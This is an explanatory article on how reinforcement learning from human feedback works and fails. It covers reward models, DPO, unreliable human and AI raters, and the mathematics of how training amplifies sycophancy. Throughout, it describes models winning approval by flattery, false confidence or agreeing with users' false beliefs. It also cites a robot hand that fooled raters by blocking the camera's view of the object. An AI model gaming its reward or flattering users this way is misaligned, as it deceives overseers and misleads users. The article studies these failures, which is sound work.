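# Preference manipulation and distribution shift in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they arise and what has been tried against them

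## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models, especially language models, on people's judgements of their answers. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model predicts people will judge highly. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write down "helpful" or "well explained" as a formula, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two independent papers from 2011. Early versions trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. By 2023, RLHF had become the usual last stage in making chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

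The method can go wrong in two ways. One is preference manipulation, where a model learns to win approval by influencing the people who judge it, through flattery, false confidence or changing what they want. The other is distribution shift, where the model drifts towards answers unlike any that people judged, so predictions of how people would judge them are unreliable. In both cases the training score rises while the answers get worse, which makes the two easy to confuse, but they arise at different points in the training pipeline.

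### From a prompt to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. OpenAI collected prompts that customers had typed into its test interface and added some written by its contractors. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and OpenAI used ordinary supervised training on roughly 13,000 examples to produce a first assistant. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine answers at a time, most of them from that first assistant. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

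A rater is any person or AI model whose judgement becomes training data in this way, including contractors and ordinary users. InstructGPT's raters were mostly judging answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what those people wanted. OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

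The reward model turns all these choices into a number for any answer whatever. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score in place of the next word. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula of 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

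$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Rewards of 2 and 1 give $\sigma(1)$, a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Rewards of 12 and 11 give exactly the same chance. Only differences count, so the scale has no natural zero, and OpenAI simply shifted it until the contractors' own model answers averaged zero.

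Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1 and the rater picked the one with the higher score, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picked the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the next update pulls the two scores closer together.

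This procedure assumes that one hidden reward function underlies all raters' choices and that disagreement is random noise around it. Pairs of InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. When OpenAI tested reward models on raters whose choices weren't used in training, the models correctly predicted 69.6% of those raters' choices. By that measure, a reward model predicts a rater's choices nearly as well as another rater would, at least on answers like those in the collected data.

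### Optimising the policy

The language model under training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. It begins as a copy of the first assistant. A second, frozen copy is the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fixed point from which developers measure how far the policy has moved. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, the objective is

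$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely generate. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score rises while quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

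This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for $r$, substitute it into the objective, and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales.

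Because the reward is divided by $\beta$ inside the exponential, a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies differences in reward. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards are 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the better one gets 73% of the probability they share; at $\beta = 0.1$ it gets 99.995%. Now suppose the reward model mistakenly scores one answer 2 points above everything else, and the reference model would write that answer once in a million times. At $\beta = 1$ the mistake hardly matters, since the answer still turns up only about seven times in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion, and the optimal policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum. It samples answers, scores them, subtracts the penalty and makes the high scorers more probable, traditionally with an algorithm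 called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training cannot reinforce an answer that never comes up in sampling, which gives some accidental protection, but it still pushes the policy towards the same optimum.

One simpler way to use the same feedback is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. Developers draw N answers from it, score them all with the reward model and keep the top one. With N = 16, no answer can become more than 16 times as likely as before, so best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation compared with the exponential above, but the model has to generate 16 answers for every one the user sees.

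Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. Solving the equation for $\pi^*$ gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count, the awkward $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

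Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. DPO takes little compute and is stable, partly because the policy writes no new answers during training. This also means that basic DPO cannot adjust to what the policy has begun to write, since its set of pairs is fixed, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

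Many chat products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes an algorithm for such data called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved answers more probable and disapproved ones less so. It doesn't need a second answer to the same prompt for comparison. With this kind of feedback, the rater is usually the person who asked the question. Lambert lists whether one person should fill both roles as an open problem because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users against the evidence.

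### What a choice reveals

All these methods assume that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) describes how economists now fit a utility function to the choices people made in some situations and use it to predict choices in situations for which no data exist. RLHF does roughly the same thing with a reward model in place of the utility function.

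*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) states that RLHF has its roots in revealed preference theory. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions RLHF inherited, including that every preference is measurable and that choices between pairs are an adequate basis for human values. It also notes that reinforcement learning developed around problems such as games and machine control, where the reward is fixed and known. Human preferences, by contrast, change over time and depend on how the options are presented.

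The economist Amartya Sen had criticised the theory long before. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) separated choice from preference. In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen wrote that economists give a person a single ranking and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual behaviour. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

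Two examples show how a person's choice can misrepresent their preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a dinner guest can take the last apple or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, though she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. A pairwise comparison would record that she prefers nothing to an apple. A rater who follows an employer's guidelines over personal taste is in much the same position. In Beck's example, the cause is a false belief. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado, and anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make poor predictions about what Sam eats next. Similarly, when a rater who wants true answers picks a false one because it sounds more certain, the choice enters the data as a preference for the false answer.

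Some philosophers have recently defended revealed preference, arguing that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of a choice unexamined. Beck disagrees, but grants that choices are the main evidence economists have. Leaving the causes unexamined is defensible when the only task is to predict which answer a rater will pick. But RLHF then trains a second model, the policy, to maximise that prediction. This makes the reasons behind the choice matter a great deal, because the policy can raise the prediction either by giving people what they want or by giving them something they mistake for it.

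### Where the two failures enter

The pipeline thus has three quantities that developers would like to be equal: the true quality of an answer, the rater's judgement of it, and the reward model's score. True quality is the true reward, the thing the developers want. The score is the proxy reward, the thing that training maximises. Call them $q$, $j$ and $r$ in that order, and put them on one scale. The error in the score then splits in two:

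$$r - q = (j - q) + (r - j).$$

Manipulation widens the gap between quality and judgement, $j - q$. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is the early catalogue of RLHF's problems, sorted by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy, put the cause plainly: raters supply approval, and a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate well. Their example is a robotic hand whose raters saw only flat images. It learned to place itself in the line of sight between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it was about to grasp the thing. The reward model had predicted the raters correctly. The raters were wrong. (The notation treats $q$ as fixed, which becomes doubtful if an answer changes what the person wants.)

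Distribution shift is the difference between the answers that the reward model learned from and those that the policy now writes. It widens the gap between score and judgement, $r - j$. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so the raters' data can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Pan and colleagues explain that as training moves the policy away from its starting point, the reward model has to extrapolate where it used to interpolate. This can happen without anyone being fooled, because raters have not seen the new answers and might reject them at once if they did.

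One way to test whether the reward model or the raters are at fault is to show the policy's new answers to fresh raters. If they dislike answers that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is predicting their judgement badly, and more labels on these answers should help. If they like the answers but a slower, better-informed check finds them worse, the raters are misjudging quality, and more labels of the same kind will only train the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more accurately. This is presumably why Casper and colleagues class misled raters as a fundamental limitation, one that a developer cannot fully remove while still doing RLHF. In practice the two errors occur together, because optimisation favours any answer with a high $r$, whether the answer is good, the rater was misled or the reward model is wrong.

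### Human feedback in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human raters. In mathematics and code, they can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 course lecture, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Some preference pairs no longer need a human rater either. If the prompt requires an answer all in lowercase, a few lines of code can pick the preferred response.

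AI judges handle much of what falls between human rating and automatic checks. A language model compares two answers under written principles or a rubric, at far lower cost than a contractor. Pan and colleagues warn that such judges tend to favour their own output and can be swayed by the order in which the answers appear. They also put human feedback, AI feedback and checkable rewards into one mathematical framework and conclude that the three differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. An AI judge is therefore still a rater, with different weaknesses from a human's. An automatic check does replace the rater's judgement, but only for the part of quality it tests, so an answer that passes a check for all-lowercase text can still be bad.

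Only the companies that train the newest models know how much human preference data goes into them. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks and costs around 500,000 dollars, and teams discard much of the early material. Newcomers often skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Ordinary users also supply judgements when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Whether a company trains on those clicks or only uses them to compare models varies by product. Written principles have become more public than the data. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. But Lambert notes that the link from such a document to the raters' data, and from the data to the finished model's behaviour, remains largely unaudited.

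## How reliable the choices of human and AI raters are

Any fault in raters' choices is already in the data when optimisation begins. The disagreement among InstructGPT's raters might reflect carelessness or honest differences in taste. Several papers from 2026 examine more closely what such choices reflect, and whether AI judges would make better ones.

### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. In a 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for the same effect in RLHF annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of the 20, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected in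 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected.

One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" as a reference to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% shows that many raters are not firmly committed to their choices, and that asking them to justify a choice is a poor check on it. It is not an error rate for preference labels, mainly because nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation, and the rater's click is already in the data by the time anyone asks for a reason. Professional annotation tools also often keep both answers on screen. Some participants who didn't object to the swap still remembered something of their choice, since in 69 of the 200 trials the explanation described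 the answer the person had really chosen. Only 42 explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). More direct evidence that labels may be unreliable is that Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

### Why accuracy hides bad labels

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by training them on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, with between 10% and 50% of the labels flipped. The reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, halved at 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage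 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer one answer with probability $p$, and a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is then flipped. The preferred answer now wins in the data with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As long as the fraction of flipped labels, $\varepsilon$, is below one half, the observed preference $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as the original preference $p$, and with enough data the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. But the gap between the two scores shrinks, and accuracy doesn't measure this because it depends only on which answer scores higher. For example, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward difference of 2.20 to a 90% preference, but flipping 20% of the labels lowers the preference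 to 74% and the difference to 1.05.

A smaller margin does harm only when other influences on the reward, such as chance patterns in the data and a general liking for long answers, do not shrink with it. If every reward difference halved, a developer could halve β and recover the same policy. Wu tested this with best-of-N, using 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts and the reward model trained on unflipped labels as the standard of quality. The gain from selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and it inevitably disappeared at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Developers should worry that the corrupted reward models' scores still rose as N grew. Even the model trained on pure noise ranked answers partly by length.

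Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in two ways, once on the pairs with the smallest margins and once on those with the largest. Errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal and reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while errors on the clear pairs reversed 23%. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns. Clear pairs may also contain overlapping information, so that the remaining correct labels can compensate for the wrong ones. The more harmful errors are probably also the more common ones, since raters can be expected to make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Developers could detect the damage by comparing their model with one trained on clean labels, but they rarely have one. The experiment did not include full reinforcement learning, and production reward models are much larger than 2 billion parameters.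 They may tolerate more errors, if the difference between Wu's two models is a guide.

### Preferences formed when the question is asked

Treating rater errors as random flips assumes that each comparison has a right label. Psychologists have long argued that people often have no existing preference to report and construct one when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. People also sometimes answer without having any opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people were asked the same question months apart, their replies on several political issues were almost random. He called these replies non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to RLHF and argue that developers should check whether responses are preferences before working out how to combine them.

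Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers class the first case as a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, and the second as a constructed preference, because the answer can reasonably seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind. They counted 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences among the 44 cases. Because all 44 were chosen for being inconsistent, we can't tell from these figures how common non-attitudes are.

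Another dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often wording matters. When 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired scores differed by at most 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Some of this variation is legitimate. A person who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model correctly represents as a reward difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where the variation comes from weighing different relevant considerations, but they object that the formula cannot distinguish such a person from one who has no preference or one who is reacting to the order or wording of the options. Having no preference is arguably the lesser problem, because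 random choices average out to a tie and mostly waste money, whereas reactions to superficial cues don't average out and a reward model can learn them.

A developer can test whether a choice reflects a real preference by showing the same pair again weeks later, reversing the order, or changing the wording while keeping the meaning. If the choice stays the same throughout, it probably reflects a real preference, but if it changes with the order or wording, it is a product of the questionnaire. If the answers vary without a pattern, the developer has to judge whether the content gives any basis for a preference, which is the weakest step in the procedure. Repetition also can't identify raters who consistently mean different things by "helpful", such as one looking for information and another for emotional support.

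Dropping the least consistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Some of that difference may be an artifact, since a person who scores nearly everything at 95 will look very consistent. It is not yet known whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### Rater-state bias

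The same rater may also judge differently when tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain, such as hours of reading disturbing material, could make raters favour answers that validate and soothe. If a share $f$ of labels comes from people in such a state, and the state shifts their preference by $\delta$, the average preference in the dataset shifts by $f\delta$. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this shift. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, an even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the soothing one, which is a reward difference of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving the soothing answer rather than the other are then about 3.3 times what they would have been without the shift.

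The choices of raters who share an employer and a work schedule may shift together, so a large workforce can provide less information than its size suggests. In one example, 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

None of these numbers comes from real raters. The paper proposes the effect and a way to audit for it, but does not measure it. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking. The most direct of its five predictions is that raters favor validating answers more as they see more distressing content, but testing this requires companies' private records. Outsiders could check whether finished models are unusually soothing when users are distressed, but a company might have deliberately designed them that way.

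### Raters who misreport on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that raters answer honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic agents once they understand how a developer will combine their answers. If the developer averages the answers, raters have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three raters want a chatbot's formality set at 4, 5 and 9, and the developer takes the mean, which is 6. The rater who wants 4 can claim to want 1 and pull the result down to 5. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be 5 whether or not that rater lied.

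Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a trade-off between discouraging dishonest labels and finding the policy that benefits raters most. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by being dishonest. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the outcome of an existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad. But with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. As a compromise, they propose a method that estimates each rater's reward function separately, takes a median, and assumes the worst within the range of uncertainty. Under further assumptions, this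 leaves raters little incentive to lie, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and labels increase. The theorems assume simple, linear reward functions, and we cannot infer from them how often real annotators label dishonestly.

Payment schemes are another possible defence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some that can reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check the right answer. For public leaderboards, where visitors vote between models, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends using verified accounts and searching for voters whose votes always help the same model.

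Other methods estimate how far to trust each rater. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, infer raters' reliability from their pattern of agreement, then train harder on a pair with a 5–0 vote than on one with a 3–2 vote. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's result, since the contested pairs may be the most informative. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and model the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 as $\sigma(\alpha_k(r_1 - r_2))$. Training ignores a rater whose value is near zero and reverses the choices of one whose value is negative. However, reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value fits the data equally well, so the data alone cannot show which raters are reliable. The method has to assume that most of them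 are, and Hosseini and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models. Both approaches also risk treating a lasting minority view as error.

Even when raters are honest, whoever collects their feedback can manipulate the results by choosing who rates what. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used raters' past judgements to choose which chatbot answers each person would rate, without changing anyone's workload or the demographic mix of raters for each answer. As a result, the trained model flagged a larger share of new answers as unsafe, with increases of 5 to 63 percentage points across four experimental designs, although the increase in one design could have been due to chance. In a separate task about road hazards, fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements reduced the collector's influence.

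### AI judges with written principles

AI judges do not get tired, and they can read very long instructions. Developers often call the written principles that guide these judges a constitution, after constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. Berlin and Swanda (2026) make the best case for such judges in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. At Cisco, they wrote a detailed constitution for each of three kinds of harmful content and gave the same text to three people and three language models. The constitution for harassment was over 300 lines long. On non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models. The models also agreed more often on hate speech and, narrowly, on harassment. People seem unable to keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

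Models can agree and still be wrong, because they can share mistakes. Content moderation is also a favourable case, because a long enough document can settle most borderline examples in advance. It is much harder to write a 300-line document that settles which of two explanations is clearer.

When a constitution is short, the choice depends heavily on the judge. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models infer lists of principles from three sets of human preferences, then used the lists to predict further choices. Either a model read the whole list and decided, or each principle was applied separately and the results were counted as votes. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Different models reading the same principle also agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, while a single model agreed with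 itself 81% of the time. None of these approaches predicted more than about two-thirds of the human choices. A list that asks for answers to be both correct and brief gives no rule for when the two conflict, so the judge has to supply one.

### Judges under pressure

Wu also ran the choice-blindness test on fifteen AI judges. An experimenter calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had in fact rejected. Nine of the fifteen accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. For some of them, this was little more than rereading their own earlier text. When Wu let the judges give only a bare choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models went on detecting the error almost perfectly. Explicit pressure worked far better than a false report. When the experimenter described the model's choice correctly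 but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median judge gave way 91% of the time. (That median covers thirteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the test for two.)

How often AI judges change their verdicts when challenged depends heavily on how the challenge is set up. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed only 1% of their verdicts when asked again. When a challenger argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed, and 74% did if the challenger cited experts. When the challenger's side was picked without regard to the judge's verdict, only 19% changed, and the judges moved no closer to the challenger's answer than they did after a neutral request to reconsider. The challenges overturned 54% of the wrong verdicts and 45% of the right ones, but they did harm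 overall because most verdicts had been right.

Whether better judges resist pressure to change their answers depends on the kind of pressure. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that stronger models abandon their position far less often than weaker ones when everyone else disagrees. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) finds that most frontier models are nearly immune to social pressure on questions of cause and effect, but are still liable to reverse their answers needlessly when the pressure targets their reasoning. According to *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), recent benchmarks show less sycophancy in the newest models.

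In the broadest test, *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta put nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through fourteen judging tasks. Another language model, adapting its arguments over ten turns, got the judges to change between 62% and 91% of their verdicts, depending on the task. Averaged over all types of pressure, Grok 4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning switched on and 65% without. GPT-5 kept 42%, GPT-5.2 70% and GPT-5.4 59%, so newer models were not always more stable. The three most stable judges were the only three that ran with reasoning on. Reasoning may matter more than general ability, but the study was not designed to test that. The researchers had picked difficult items, which inflated the effect of milder pressure, and they had no human raters for comparison.

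Most AI judges that supply training labels give one verdict without being challenged, so the more relevant figure for them is how often a verdict changes after trivial alterations, such as repeating the question or reversing the order of arguments. In *Jagged Judges* this was between 2% and 9%, which compares well with the inconsistency of human raters. But an answer can itself contain an appeal to authority or a confident false claim, which could sway the judge's first verdict. None of these experiments tested that. Disagreement between models is an easily obtained warning sign, since the verdicts most likely to change in *Jagged Judges* were those on which the nine models had disagreed before any challenge. A developer could send those cases to people, though people may well be unsure about them too.

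## How a small bias towards agreement is amplified

Language models often become more sycophantic during preference training, and this can happen even when raters have only a slight preference for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common, and by how much. Their mathematics applies to any behaviour that someone can recognise in an answer, including the soothing tone that concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, but most of the evidence is about agreement with users' false beliefs.

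### The covariance condition

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For sycophancy, $g = 1$ when the user has expressed a false belief and the answer endorses it. The optimal policy reweights the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, so the rate of the behaviour after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z(x)}.$$

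The rate before training is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]$, which is the same as $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]/Z(x)$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Since $Z(x)$ is positive, optimisation raises the behaviour exactly when it correlates with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so their formulas have $\beta r$ where these have $r/\beta$.)

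The result is easier to use in terms of odds. If $p$ is the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers, then training changes the odds of agreement from $p/(1-p)$ to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Suppose the reference model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher than any correction. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7. At β = 1, training multiplies those odds by $e$, which raises the rate of agreement to 54%. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is $e^2$ and the rate is 76%. At β = 0.1 the rate is 99.99%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and a one-point difference means only that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

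Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, so training amplifies the bias little when the reference model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. This protection is only partial, because a small β can make even very rare answers common.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and whether agreement becomes more common depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. When optimisation is strong, the result depends much more on the few highest scores. For example, suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. The average favours agreement, and at β = 2 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 0.5 it falls to 7%, because the policy now puts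 most of its probability on the corrections that score 3.

Best-of-N behaves similarly, except that it depends only on the ranking of answers, not on the distance between their scores. The change in the behaviour's rate is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. In the 30% example, best-of-N picks an agreeing answer unless all N drafts are corrections, so the rate is $1 - 0.7^N$. That is 76% with four drafts and 99.7% with sixteen, and these rates would be the same if agreement added only a hundredth of a point to the score.

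### From raters' comparisons to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability $P$, the difference in reward is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Averaging this over mixed pairs gives the mixed-pair bias statistic,

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

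where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting answer, both from the reference model. If raters' choices really follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has enough data and capacity to learn them, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a majority of comparisons favouring agreement does not guarantee that training will increase it, because rare but lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose all agreeing answers score 0, and nine in ten corrections are a little stiff and score −0.41, so raters choose agreement over them 60% of the time. The other tenth are superb explanations that score 4.60 and beat agreement 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all mixed pairs, but $B$ is −0.09, and training at β = 1 cuts agreement from 30% to 4%.

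Swapping the two groups shows that training can increase agreement even when raters prefer it less than half the time. If raters strongly prefer one agreeing answer in ten to a correction, but slightly prefer a correction to the rest, they choose the correction 54% of the time overall, and training still raises agreement from 30% to 82%. A developer who only counted how often raters preferred agreement would wrongly predict the effect of training in both cases. The best agreeing answer matters more than the typical one because the policy can learn to write it every time.

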